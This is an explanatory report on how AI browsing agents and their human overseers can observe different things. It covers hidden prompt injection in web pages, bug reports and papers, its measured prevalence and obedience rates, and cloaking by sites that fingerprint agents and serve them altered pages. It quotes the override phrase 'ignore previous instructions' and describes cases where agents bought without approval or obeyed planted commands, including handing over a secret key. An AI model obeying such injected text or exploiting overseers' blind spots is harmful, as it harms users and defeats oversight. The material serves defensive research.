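# Environments that show AI agents a different world than they show human overseers

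## What an agent observes and what its overseer observes

An AI agent is a model that pursues a task over several steps by reading inputs and using tools such as a web browser. Companies sell agents that shop, book flights and fill in forms, often in accounts the user has already logged in to. An overseer is a person who approves, monitors, audits or grades what an agent does, such as a customer confirming an order or a researcher scoring a test. Both rely on observations, which are the information that reaches them, such as a screenshot, a page's text or a log entry. An observation gap is a difference between what the agent and the overseer observe about the same situation. It matters because the overseer judges the agent's choices by their own understanding of events, which may be wrong.

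### One purchase from start to finish

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a black electric kettle for less than $40, with delivery by Friday. The agent's browser sends a request to a shop's server. The request includes a network address and technical details of the browser, which reveal something about who is asking. Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, the documentation for letting Claude models operate a browser, describes a setup in which the developer's own application runs the browser and websites receive the application's network identity.

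The server sends a file of HTML, the markup language of web pages, and scripts that fetch more material. The browser runs the scripts, assembles the results into the DOM (its internal tree of the page's elements, including invisible ones) and draws the rendered page on a screen. Much of the material comes from companies other than the shop, such as advertisers, review services and payment processors. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) cites measurements that found third parties on 92% of web pages, and 66 third parties on the median site among the top thousand. Third parties load further third parties, so about half of websites display content that they did not load themselves, and even the shop's owner may not know exactly what appeared around the kettle.

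The code around the model, known as the harness, converts this page into an image or a block of text before the model receives it. In Anthropic's text format, the shop's main button might become one line containing the word "button", the label "Add to cart" and a tag such as ref_12. The model replies with a request to click ref_12, and the harness performs the click and returns a new observation. This loop runs until the model writes a final answer. The model can also send a click, some typing and a press of Enter as a single batch. The harness need not return a screenshot after each action, so the model may never receive the page as it was between those actions.

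The user sees different parts of the same events. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes how Google's browser handles such an errand. A work log lists each step as the agent takes it, and the user can stop the task or take it over. Before a purchase, the agent tries to pause and either ask permission or leave the last step to the user. Chrome also has a separate model vet each proposed action. Google gives that model only a description of the action and no raw page content, so that nothing on the page can corrupt it directly. Parker acknowledges that this leaves the model with less context. After the order goes through, the user may be left with only a one-sentence report that the kettle cost $34.99 and will arrive on Thursday.

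Agents do not always pause before payment. Iqbal recounts a test in which researchers sent Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, to a fake Walmart shop to buy an Apple Watch. On some attempts, the browser filled in the saved address and payment card and placed the order in seconds without requesting approval, so an overseer would have had nothing to judge until after the purchase.

### The forms in which a page reaches an agent

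Harnesses mostly reuse views of a page that engineers built for other purposes. Iqbal points out that screenshots are suited to people, the DOM to scripts, and the accessibility tree, a simplified description of the page, to screen readers and other assistive software. Each view leaves out information that its original purpose did not require.

A screenshot comes closest to what a person sees. It keeps layout, colour, relative size and pictures, and it works even where there is no tidy underlying structure. For that reason *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate desktops, phones and websites, uses screenshots alone in its main results. A screenshot of the visible window leaves out everything further down the page, so the agent has to scroll to find the delivery terms. Kulikowski and More also note in *Build agent-friendly websites*, Google's guide for web developers, that an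 agent may locate a button in the image but have no information about what it triggers. Working from screenshots also reduces precision. In *Building Browser Agents*, Vardanyan (2025), the founder of a company that makes a browser agent, tested OpenAI's since-discontinued Atlas browser on calendar widgets with cells 24 pixels wide. Atlas, which behaved like an agent working from screenshots, often failed to pick the right day and sometimes spent several minutes trying.

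*When Agents See Differently* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026), a study of phone agents, observes that a screenshot file can retain content that a person looking at the physical display cannot see or would hardly notice. The paper calls the gap between what the agent and the person see "human-agent UI desynchronization".

The DOM, or the HTML behind it, keeps much that a picture of the page loses, such as how elements nest, what attributes they have and where links lead. If a "Buy Now" button sits inside the container for a particular kettle, an agent can infer that the button buys that kettle. The DOM may also include material that the page hides, places off-screen or makes less prominent. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes this as changing the agent's "information boundary". But *Mind the Web* (2025) warns that an agent that reads only the DOM can miss what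 a picture or an advertisement conveys. If a shop prints "refurbished" inside the product photograph, for example, human visitors can read it but such an agent may not.

Raw markup is also extremely long. Vardanyan gives the example of a text box labelled "Total Weight (kg)" that took more than 100 lines of HTML. In the accessibility tree, the same box takes two entries, one for the heading and one for the field, which are all an agent needs to type into it. The tree keeps roles, names and states ("button", "Add to cart", "focused") and discards decoration. What it keeps depends on how carefully the site's developers labelled things. Vardanyan found well-known form builders with unlabelled buttons, and trees that failed to reflect which layer of a page was on top, so an agent might click something behind an open dialog box. Iqbal notes that the tree also omits hidden form fields, which the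 browser submits with the rest of the form. A person looking at the screen would not see these fields either, so the agent and overseer can agree about an order when both are unaware of part of it.

Extracted text discards the most. Anthropic's version returns the visible words of a page and prioritizes the main article, which suits a news story better than a checkout. Settings also affect what the agent observes. In the same documentation, the harness cuts off an accessibility tree at 50,000 characters and tells the model it was cut, and an optional parameter controls whether the tree includes elements outside the visible window. Two agents using the same tool on the same page can therefore start from different observations. Over a long task, some developers, including Vardanyan, also compress earlier observations to save space, so by the time the agent reaches the checkout, it may have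 only a brief record of the product page.

Many current agents combine a screenshot with some form of structure, and the two can disagree. *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined naturally occurring disagreements on 38 live websites, using 225 elements whose value in the page's structure differed from the value on screen. Some were prices, clocks or counters that had changed in the seconds between the capture of the structure and the capture of the screenshot. The researchers asked four openly available models what the screen showed. When the structure held an outdated value, the models reported that value in 38% to 88% of cases. When the mismatch was only a differently worded description, they followed the structure in at most 8% of cases. Given the image alone, they read the screen correctly at least 94% of the time across the study's natural mismatches.

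These models are small compared with the ones behind commercial agents, and only 42 test items, from 11 sites, involved outdated values, so the exact rates may not generalize. Larger models can show the same tendency. OpenAI's gpt-5.4 followed the structure in 55% of a separate set of cases in which the researchers had deliberately altered it. Two people given both the screenshots and the structure for 120 of the study's items followed the conflicting structure 3% of the time. An overseer who saw the kettle's price change to $44 on screen would find it hard to guess that the agent was still using $39.

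Another weakness of all the text forms is that they put the user's request, the shop's words and a stranger's words into one stream. This allows prompt injection, in which a model treats text in outside content as an instruction instead of as data. For example, a customer review could tell any AI shopper to choose a different kettle, and the model has no fully reliable way to recognise that the instruction did not come from the user.

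### Where observation gaps come from

One source of the gap is that software converts the same file differently for the agent and the overseer. Web pages are the most familiar case, but this also happens with Office documents. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) examined ten programs that extract text from Office documents and found 31 ways their output could differ from what a person sees on opening the document. An attacker can use such differences to plant text that machines read but people don't see.

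The difference can also arise earlier, when the server sends different files to different visitors. *Beyond the Landing Page* (2026) compared visits by human participants with automated visits to the same pages. Sites denied the participants access to at most 0.4% of pages, but denied three configurations of an ordinary browser-automation program access to 3.9% to 7.2%. The AI agents in the study were not denied access to any of those pages. Sites could still single agents out, though. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) trained a classifier that told seven browsing agents apart from people, largely by how they typed, scrolled and moved the mouse. Cloaking, in which a site serves different content at the same address to deceive, depends on this kind of recognition.

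The overseer may also have watched the agent in a different environment from the one where it now works. A developer who wants to know whether an agent shops sensibly will usually test it in a sandbox, an isolated copy of a shop where no order is real. Iqbal notes that self-hosted test pages lack the live third parties found on real pages. The developer may therefore observe the sandbox completely and accurately, but not see the advertisements, pop-ups and third-party widgets that the agent meets in real use.

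The overseer's record can also omit things the agent saw. Even if the shop served everyone the same page and the harness converted it without loss, a user who reads "added kettle to cart" in a log has not seen the two cheaper kettles beside it or the notice about delivery on Monday. The overseer has less information than the agent in this case, even though the shop showed the agent the same page as everyone else.

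### The size of a gap and the reason for it

The size of a difference between what an agent and its overseer observe is a poor guide to how much it matters, and a worse guide to what anyone intended by it. Reducing 100 lines of markup to two entries removes nearly all of the text but nothing needed to fill in a box. One sentence added to a product review can change which product an agent buys.

Some gaps are protective. Chrome's design withholds from the model any embedded frame whose source is unrelated to the task, so the user sees a page's banner advertisements and the agent does not. Google did this to keep hostile text away from the agent. Other gaps are commercial. Wang and colleagues describe publishers who object to bots that consume their content without bringing human readers, and who may want to charge automated visitors for each page. Still other gaps are attacks. The Decoder's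 *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps* reports on a catalogue of "AI agent traps" that lists the agent's perception and the human supervisor as separate targets.

Many differences between what an agent observes and what its overseer observes are unintentional. In *Beyond the Landing Page*, an agent built on the Browser Use software encountered 1.71 times as many trackers (third-party code that follows visitors) as people did on the same pages. The agent also stayed longer, for a median of 26.6 seconds compared with 6.8 for the participants. When the researchers cut each of the agent's visits to the length of the matching human visit, the ratio fell to 0.95. For a second agent, the same correction lowered the ratio from 1.76 to 1.28, so visit length explained only part of the difference. An overseer who finds a discrepancy has to rule out explanations like visit length before concluding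 that a website treats agents differently.

### Why opening the same address later is not a check

If the wrong kettle arrives, the user might open the shop's address from the log, see an ordinary page with the right kettle at the right price, and conclude that the agent made a mistake. That conclusion may be correct, but the visit doesn't establish it, because the shop may have shown the agent a different page.

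A user who later opens the address an agent visited may not see what the agent saw, because the server and its third parties compose a new response to each request. By the evening the price, the stock and the advertisements may all have changed; some of the values that Zhang and colleagues recorded went out of date within seconds. The site may also classify the visitor differently, since the request now comes from the user's own connection and browser, with the user's own cookies and mouse movements. The page may be in a different state too, because the agent may have scrolled, opened a menu or put something in the cart before it made its choice. Finally, the user sees a rendered page, while the agent may have worked from a truncated accessibility tree, so they may have read different content even if the server sent both the same file.

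A page that looks different on the second visit also proves little, because ordinary updates could have changed it. To check the agent's choice of kettle, the overseer needs the image or text that the harness passed to the model, saved at the step when the agent made that choice.

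## Text that machines read and people do not see

A web page can contain instructions that an agent reads but its overseer never sees, even when the server sends both the same file. *Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) describes a small test of this. In September 2026, Saxton published a fake council web page about bin collections, which gave the price as £52 a year, and planted six instructions in it for any AI system reading it. One was to tell the user the service was free. Others were to run a command and to email configuration files to an outside address.

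The six instructions were in different places on the page. One was in an HTML comment, a note in the code that browsers never display. The others were in a block hidden by the page's styling, white text on a white background, the alt text of an image (a description for people who cannot see it), a one-pixel element, and a visible note addressed to AI assistants. The software that turned the page into text for the model kept the words between the tags and ignored the styling. It dropped the comment and the alt text, so those two instructions never reached the model. The other four arrived as ordinary text, although a person looking at the page would have seen only the visible note.

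Saxton then asked about the bins through three routes, one of them a research agent that could run commands and send email. Each time, the system gave the correct price, listed the four instructions as untrusted text and carried out none of them. A test of one page and one home-built system cannot show how often models obey such text, but it does distinguish whether a hidden instruction reaches the model from whether the model acts on it.

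### Where the text sits and which agents receive it

Some text in a server's response never becomes part of the rendered page. The response begins with HTTP headers, which are lines of technical information for the browser. A site's owner can add a header with any wording. The HTML file that follows may contain comments, metadata such as the description shown in link previews, and structured data, which describes the page to search engines. Other text is part of the page, but its styling keeps people from reading it. The letters may be the same color as the background, one pixel tall, positioned off the screen or covered by another element.

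The form of input a harness uses determines which of these reach the model. The table shows what usually happens, though individual tools differ.

| Where the text is | Screenshot | Accessibility tree | Extracted text | HTML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP header | No | No | No | No |
| Comment, metadata or structured data | No | Rarely | Rarely | Yes |
| Alt text or label for screen readers | No | Yes | Rarely | Yes |
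| Block that the styling switches off | No | No | Often | Yes |
| Tiny, covered or background-coloured text | Rarely | Usually | Usually | Yes |

Headers reach a model only if the harness passes on the server's whole response. A harness that uses screenshots avoids most hidden text, but images can also carry instructions. Google DeepMind's catalogue *AI Agent Traps* describes slight changes to an image's pixels that people do not notice but that can steer a model.

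The catalogue sorts attacks into six categories by target: an agent's perception, its reasoning, its memory and learning, its actions, the interactions among many agents, or the human overseer. Attacks on perception include hidden text, images with encoded instructions, commands concealed in the syntax of formatting languages such as Markdown, and pages that add an instruction only when the visitor appears to be an agent, which the next section covers. The Decoder quotes Franklin as saying that every type of attack has a documented proof of concept, but the paper describes attacks on groups of agents and on overseers as more theoretical.

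A harness cannot treat all invisible text as hostile, because most of it has an ordinary purpose. Alt text, for example, lets blind users follow a page. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) examined 142.7 million posts on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. Not counting routine machine markers, 3.4% of the posts contained text that GitHub does not display. Most of it was notes to human editors, leftover text and markers for software tools.

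In July 2026, someone filed a bug report with the project behind Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. The project's maintainers saw a routine complaint about a crash. An agent that received the raw text also got a comment telling the project's duplicate-finding agent to copy an access token to a place where later steps might leak it. A maintainer who reread the report on GitHub's website to find out why the agent had behaved strangely would have found nothing wrong with it.

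### Hidden instructions in research papers

Documents also store text separately from its appearance, so language models read white text on a white PDF page like any other text, as Keuper notes in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025). Some researchers used this to influence peer review. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, found 18 manuscripts on the preprint server arXiv with concealed instructions to AI reviewers. Ten contained instructions to write a positive review, three to recommend accepting the paper, and two to do both. The other three contained an outline of the review, with strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention.

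One defence of the practice was that the text would expose reviewers who used AI against the rules. Lin finds this hard to believe, because a trap does not need wording that benefits the author. The organisers of ICML, a machine-learning conference, made a similar distinction in a 2025 statement, accepting hidden prompts meant to detect AI use but not those meant to obtain a favourable review (quoted in Willison, 2025).

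The following year ICML's organisers set such a trap themselves. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how they hid an instruction in every submitted paper telling AI models to include two phrases in the review, drawn at random from a list of 170,000. They identified 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by people who had used AI after agreeing not to, and rejected 497 papers that those reviewers had submitted. In tests before the deadline, most models followed the hidden instructions more than 80% of the time.

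Finding hidden text does not reveal who put it there. NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, also planted hidden instructions in papers in 2026. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that the reviewer Sören Auer converted a paper to a Word document, saw the instructions and rejected the paper, assuming its authors were cheating. Auer withdrew the objection after finding hidden prompts in a second paper. Nakibly and Babo found the same problem on GitHub, where a project's template can insert hidden text into everything outsiders post. If they had not checked for those templates, they would have blamed the wrong person for 60% of the instructions their software had confirmed.

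### How much hidden text is on the web

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as "ignore previous instructions". The addresses came from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The researchers added results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, and reviewed the matches to remove tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. That left 15,387 instances of prompt injection on 11,722 pages. Of those pages, 9,676 came from Common Crawl, about eight per million addresses searched. The rest came from searching Censys and Shodan for the phrases, so they add examples but don't show how common the practice is.

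About 70% of the instances were in places that browsers never display. HTTP headers held 7,887, more than half of the total, and most of those used an invented header called X-AI. Another 4,608 were in ordinary page elements, which the researchers loaded in a browser in January 2026. They classified 2,703 of these as hidden, most often through colour, overlapping elements or position. Together with the text that browsers never display, these make up the 87% that the paper counts as not visible. The remaining 13% was mostly text that had disappeared before the check, and the researchers confirmed only 236 instances, or 1.5% of the total, as visible.

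Their fairly broad definition of hidden text included text with a contrast ratio below 4.5 to 1, the minimum that accessibility guidelines recommend for ordinary text, so a determined reader could have made out some of it. This caveat applies only to text in page elements, because headers are not displayed on the page.

Site operators had placed 78% of the instances themselves. Another 20% were in material that a platform hosts for others, such as job advertisements, and 1.4% were in users' comments and posts. Many of the operators seem to have been trying to repel or punish the bots that copy their pages. The commonest purpose, with 8,894 instances, was to disrupt AI systems, usually by demanding junk output. One page's instruction was to print the word "cabbage" five million times. About 4,100 instances tried to restrict the reuse of personal information or copyrighted work, and about 3,100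 tried to expose bots, for example by having them begin a job application with "I AM A BOT". Some 1,500 promoted a product, a source or a job candidate. Only 13 sought secrets such as passwords for other software. (One instance could have several purposes.)

Much of this text was copied. With only details varied, 54 templates accounted for 95% of the instances, and one template appeared on 1,463 pages on only two hosts. The number of pages is therefore a poor measure of how many people are doing this.

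The text can stay in place for a long time. The researchers looked up older copies of the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive. Of the pages with a copy from three months earlier, 93% already contained an injection, as did 77% of those with a copy from six months earlier and 66% of those with a copy from a year earlier. These figures leave out any text that site owners had removed by October 2025. Instructions in page elements were less durable in the browser check, where 34% were gone by January 2026.

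*AI threats in the wild*, a scan Google published in April 2026, covered several monthly editions of Common Crawl, each with two to three billion pages. Google first searched for known phrases, then used its Gemini model to judge the intent of each passage, and people checked the results. The scan found pranks, guidance for AI summaries, promotion of businesses and attempts to keep agents away, one of which sent them to a page that never finished loading. A small number of instructions aimed to steal data, and others aimed to delete the user's files. Google considered these crude and found little sign that attackers were using the more advanced methods security researchers had published.

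Even so, detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the underlying counts, so the increase may have started from a very small number. Theft was rare in both scans, but they are not independent evidence because both relied mainly on Common Crawl. That archive leaves out most social media and pages behind logins. It also contains only what sites served to its own crawler, so a site that showed an instruction only to AI agents would look clean in both scans.

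Searching for known phrases causes further omissions. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses unfamiliar wording, most other languages and text inside images. Nakibly and Babo tried a comparable list of phrases on a month of GitHub posts. After they set aside posts by project owners and AI review tools, 123 candidates remained, of which 116 were false alarms, often from people discussing prompt injection. They switched to looking for concealment, whatever the wording, and then used AI models and manual review to determine what the concealed text was for. (A later section describes how to detect hidden text by comparing what people and agents receive.)

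The search found 2,281 hidden texts for AI agents, about 16 per million posts. Two thirds were messages that projects had left for their own agents, and 43 were attacks. Between June and September 2026, the rate in new posts more than doubled.

Text can manipulate an AI without being hidden or containing instructions. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes an experiment in which rewording papers, without changing their scientific content, raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points. A search for suspicious phrases or invisible text would not detect such rewording.

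### How often models obeyed it

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models follow the instructions the team had collected. They picked 100 different instructions at random, each with a page that contained it, and asked 13 models to summarise the pages. Every model received every page in four formats: plain text, HTML, the server's full response, and a structured snapshot of the rendered page. They read all 5,200 results to see whether the model had followed the planted instruction instead of summarising the page.

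Models did so in 81 runs, or 1.6%. Plain text had the highest rate, at 3.9% across all models. The plain-text rate was 8%, or about 24 of 300 runs, among the three smallest models, which have at most 8 billion parameters. The rate across all models was 1.1% each for HTML and the snapshot, and 0.2% for the full response.

The researchers attribute this difference to markup, which can reveal that a sentence comes from an invisible element. In plain text, the same sentence looks like any other. That explanation is plausible, though failed runs may also account for a small part of the difference. Because some models could not process such long pages, 20% of the runs with HTML files and 26% of those with full responses produced nothing usable. Excluding the failed runs raises the HTML rate only to about 1.4%.

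A bigger uncertainty is how many of the 100 instructions reached the models. Converting a page to plain text removes headers and comments, and a snapshot can leave out switched-off blocks. The paper does not report how many instructions survived each conversion. In Saxton's test, two of the six did not survive. A model that never received an instruction would count as having resisted it, so models may obey the instructions they do receive more often than these figures suggest.

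Small models pointed out the planted text in 5% of runs, medium-sized models in 21%, and large models in 14%, so recognition did not rise steadily with size. The two closed-source models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 mini, whose sizes are not public, pointed it out in 25% of runs and obeyed it in 0.6%. In six runs across the study, a model identified the instruction as malicious but followed it anyway, for example by switching to German. The task limited the possible harm, because a model that writes a summary has no shopping cart or email account to misuse. The researchers did not measure whether the same text would affect an agent's later actions.

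### Why attack benchmarks report higher rates

*AI Agent Traps* cites success rates of 15% to 29%, up to 86%, and over 80%. The studies behind these figures each measured something different, and none measured the same thing as Khodayari and colleagues.

*Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs* (Verma and Yadav, 2025) reports the lowest range. Verma and Yadav built 141 pages in two versions, one clean and one with a hidden instruction, and asked two models for summaries. The instruction changed the summary in 29% of cases for Meta's Llama 4 Scout and 16% for Google's smaller Gemma 9B. The paper's example instruction was to write like a pirate, which is compatible with summarising a page. The models also received the full HTML, including comments and metadata. In Verma and Yadav's breakdown, every success came from metadata, comments, transparent text or hidden scripts, although Franklin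 and colleagues mention labels for screen readers among the successful hiding places.

The 86% figure comes from WASP, a benchmark that Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in December 2025. It is the top of the 16% to 86% range given in *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026), and it includes agents that an attack only partially diverted. As Franklin and colleagues acknowledge, the attackers fully achieved their goals much less often. The figure of over 80% comes from *Mind the Web* (2025), cited earlier for what agents miss when they read only the DOM. In that study, malicious commands disguised as helpful guidance for the task got five web agents to leak files, passwords and other private data.

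These results are compatible with the rate of 1.6% for text found on the open web. Benchmark designers write instructions that they expect to work and put them where the agent will read them. Most of the text that Khodayari and colleagues collected was recycled and not adapted to the agent's task, and it often contained absurd demands. The ICML result supports this explanation. The organisers made their text just as invisible as the text on those web pages, but they asked for two harmless phrases in a review that the model was already writing, and most models complied.

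Attacks can also use visible text. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) put its instructions where any user can write, such as the location field of a calendar event, on copies of six popular sites. Attack success rates differed very little across three forms of observation, tested separately and in combination. Changing the observation format can remove an instruction in a hidden comment, but offers little protection against one in a field that every format includes.

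Nakibly and Babo examined 43 attacks written by real people, some of whom had clearly studied their targets. About one in five attacks named the agent's actual tools or output fields. The researchers replayed the attacks offline against five models, and one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. When they removed HTML comments, which the maintainers could not see anyway, no model carried out any of the attacks in the replay.

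In Saxton's system, once a model has read a web page, a separate program blocks it from writing files, sending messages or running commands for the rest of that run. Saxton does not rely on the model to recognise and refuse an instruction, because the next page may have better wording. But the block would not have stopped the model from reporting that the bin service was free, since it can give a wrong answer without using tools.

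## Websites that recognise an agent and serve it another page

Some websites can recognise an AI agent and send it a different page from the one people receive. Text hidden in a shared page can be found by anyone who reads the source code, but here the altered content is absent from the human version. *A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) describes this form of cloaking in two steps. The server checks a visitor's traits for signs of an AI agent, then chooses which page to send. It sends the altered page only to visitors that are very probably agents, while people, search engvines' crawlers and visitors of uncertain type get the ordinary one. A shop could use this to tell agents that only its $39 kettle will arrive by Friday, while people who open the same address see four cheaper kettles with the same delivery date.

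Researchers have measured recognition far more thoroughly than selection.

### What a site can learn about a visitor, and when

A server has some information about a visitor before it sends a page. The visitor's network address suggests whether the connection comes from a home or a data centre. The browser also sends a list of the encryption methods it supports, which varies between programs. The request includes a User-Agent header, in which the software gives its name. Some AI companies' bots identify themselves there with names such as ChatGPT-User or PerplexityBot. ChatGPT's agent also signs its requests, using an identity standard covered in the next section.

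Other headers can reveal an agent that does not identify itself. Kang and colleagues ran six agents 30 times each on their own website. Every request from the Anthropic, Google and OpenAI agents contained "HeadlessChrome", a form of Chrome that runs without a visible window, and none specified a preferred language, as browsers normally do. Requests from the open-source agent Browser Use did specify a language, but 89% of them had combinations of headers that the researchers considered impossible for a real browser. Some of these traits may come from the researchers' set-up, because developers who use such models often supply the browser themselves.

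Once the page has loaded, its scripts can read further traits, such as the screen size, the fonts and the number of processor cores. In tests by Wang and colleagues, ChatGPT Agent had a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels and 13 processor cores, and *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) reports the same values from separate tests. Few people's computers would match that combination. Typing, scrolling and mouse movements come last, because scripts can record them only once the visitor interacts with the page.

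Fayolle and colleagues measured how much each kind of technical information contributes. They visited test sites with six AI agents, three browser-automation programs and their own browsers, then trained a classifier to tell these visitors apart without using their behaviour. They report the results as F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. If a classifier labels 100 sessions as ChatGPT Agent and 90 of them really are, its precision is 0.90. If there were 120 ChatGPT Agent sessions in all, its recall is 90 out of 120, or 0.75. The formula is

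F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which gives 0.82 in this example. A perfect classifier scores 1. When there are several types of visitor, researchers average the scores across the types.

| Information used | When a site has it | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption methods | As the connection opens | 0.42 |
| Network address | As the connection opens | 0.54 |
| Address and encryption methods | Before the server sends a page | 0.79 |
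| Headers and browser traits | Mostly after the page's scripts have run | 0.93 |
| All of the above | After the page's scripts have run | 0.99 |

The classifier could use address and encryption methods alone to identify agents that run in a company's cloud. Agents on the researchers' own computers were harder to identify because they shared a network, and often encryption settings, with the researchers' ordinary browsers. The classifier needed browser traits to tell the two apart.

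What a site can change depends on when it recognises the agent. If the server recognises a cloud agent when the connection opens, it can replace the whole page from the start. If the agent runs in the user's own browser, the site may have to send an ordinary page first and use scripts on that page to collect more information. The scripts can then rewrite the page in place, or the server can alter the next page the agent requests.

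Kang and colleagues recommend a similar sequence to publishers who want to protect their content. The publisher puts a harmless page in front of the site, identifies the visitor, and then decides what to serve. In their test, the classifier's F1 score passed 0.6 after three requests, mainly because of headers and encryption settings. Wang and colleagues found that a classifier using both browser traits and behaviour stopped improving after about a minute of activity, and one using behaviour alone after about three minutes.

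A shop could identify an agent while the agent compares kettles, then alter only the checkout page it serves to that agent. Someone who tested the shop's front page with the same agent would find nothing wrong. Real sites already refuse automated visitors more often on later pages than on the first. In *Beyond the Landing Page*, sites refused one ordinary automated browser on 0.2% of first pages but on 10.4% of the second to sixth pages of the same sites.

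### How reliable recognition is

FP-Agent (Wang et al., May 2026) is the most detailed test of recognising agents from their behaviour. The researchers built a website with a flight-booking form, a shop and a forum, and gave each visitor a separate address to track who had produced which data. Seven agents completed 1,000 trials each: Atlas, ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome, Comet, Manus, Browser Use and Skyvern. The researchers also collected 546 sessions from 56 undergraduates. A classifier trained on 80% of the sessions then labelled each of the rest as human or as one of the seven agents.

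The classifier reached an F1 of 0.82 using 418 browser traits and 0.999 using 50 measures of behaviour. The browser traits were less useful because Atlas, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome looked identical when they ran on the same Mac.

People moved the mouse along a path, while every agent's pointer jumped straight to its target. Atlas, ChatGPT Agent and Comet pasted text instead of typing it. Manus typed, but averaged 1.4 milliseconds between keys. Skyvern filled in long text all at once except for the last 20 characters, which it typed. People typed far more slowly and irregularly, and often pressed one key before releasing the previous one.

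The score of 0.999 is for agents and tasks that appeared in the classifier's training data. When Wang and colleagues trained it on two of the tasks and tested it on the third, the F1 score based on behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser traits raised it to between 0.93 and 0.97. The classifier also could not label an agent missing from its training data as a new type.

The human comparison groups are another weakness. The students in FP-Agent used their own computers, none of which shared a browser fingerprint with an agent, but Wang and colleagues warn that such overlap could occur in practice. All 30 participants in the study by Kang and colleagues used the researchers' laptop, so the classifier may have partly learned to recognise that laptop as human. Fayolle and colleagues served as their own human visitors, using two Linux machines.

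A real site also has a different mix of visitors from FP-Agent's data, which contained about 13 agent sessions for every human one. Suppose 1% of a shop's visitors are agents, and its classifier catches all of them but also mislabels 1% of people. About half the visitors it flags would then be people. If the shop cloaks, each of those people sees the altered page and might report it. The operator can reduce that risk by serving the altered page only to visitors who are most clearly agents. The site would then miss many agents but could still deceive the others.

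Wang and colleagues also switched on the free controls against AI bots from Cloudflare, a company that many websites use for security. The controls fully blocked only Manus, probably because Manus identifies itself, and the other six agents finished their tasks. The test measured only what the free tools block, and Cloudflare's paid service may recognise more. An agent's success in reaching a page is also poor evidence that the site classified it as human, because a site can recognise an agent without blocking it. In the tests by Fayolle and colleagues, OpenClaw and one version of Claude for Chrome got past all nine combinations of defences, yet the classifier could still identify them.

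Disguising an agent can make it easier to spot. Crawl4AI's stealth mode, for example, reported a value for the browser's notification permission that does not exist in the web standard. But Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues (2026), in *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?*, built an agent specifically to look human, and it passed the detectors they tried.

A site may be able to tell which model is operating the browser. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolls, key presses and pauses of 14 models as they worked on Wikipedia and Amazon, and trained a classifier to identify the models from this behaviour. When every model ran in the same harness, F1 for individual models ranged from 0.45 to 0.96, compared with about 0.07 for guessing. The classifier dropped to near chance when the models ran in a harness it had not been trained on, but training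 it on both harnesses brought the average F1 back to between 0.74 and 0.81. An attacker could use such a classifier to choose wording known to work on the identified model, though the researchers did not test this.

### Giving every visitor different text

A site can also serve different versions without knowing in advance which visitors are AI systems. Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* to find out how chatbots get their information. They created 20 websites about invented people and companies, with ten details on each that changed from visitor to visitor. One visitor might read that Alice came from New York and liked ice cream, and another that she came from Los Angeles and liked pie. The server treated each combination of declared name and network as a separate visitor and always gave that visitor the same details. Each site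 had an average of 592 such visitors.

After two months, the researchers asked 22 chatbots about the people and companies. If a chatbot answered that Alice came from New York, its information had probably come from the visitor that received the version saying so. They ignored cases with only one matching detail. They estimated the chance of two details matching by coincidence at about one in a million.

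Eighteen of the chatbots repeated planted details. Six of them repeated text that the sites had served to visitors identifying themselves as ordinary browsers. A rule that matches the names of AI companies' bots would have missed those visits.

Ten of the 18 chatbots repeated text that the sites had served to the crawlers of Google, Bing or Brave. In many cases, the chatbot's maker did not own the search engine. A dishonest site could therefore reach a chatbot's users by altering only the page it serves to a search engine's crawler. An auditor who visited the site while identifying as the chatbot's own bot might receive the ordinary page and wrongly conclude that the site was honest.

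The researchers then took half of the sites offline and told all bots to stay away from the other half. Over the next two weeks, 12 of the 18 chatbots kept repeating details from both groups. If a site had served false information, its operator could have deleted the evidence while the chatbots were still repeating the falsehoods. The chatbots answer questions from search results and stored copies, so the finding applies less to an agent that loads a shop's live page and clicks on it.

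### Demonstrations of agent-only pages

Zychlinski, of the software company JFrog, tested the whole sequence on one internal website. People who opened it saw ordinary documentation for programmers. When the server recognised an agent, it sent a page that asked the agent to prove its identity with a secret key stored on the user's computer. Zychlinski visited the site with Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro in turn, and reports that the attack succeeded with all three.

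The request was the main content of the agent's page, so a filter for invisible text would not have removed it. But the paper does not report the number of attempts or which traits the server used to recognise Cursor. It also includes no comparison in which people and agents received the same page, so the agents might have handed over the key just as readily on a page that everyone could see. With cloaking, though, a person who opens the address has no reason for suspicion.

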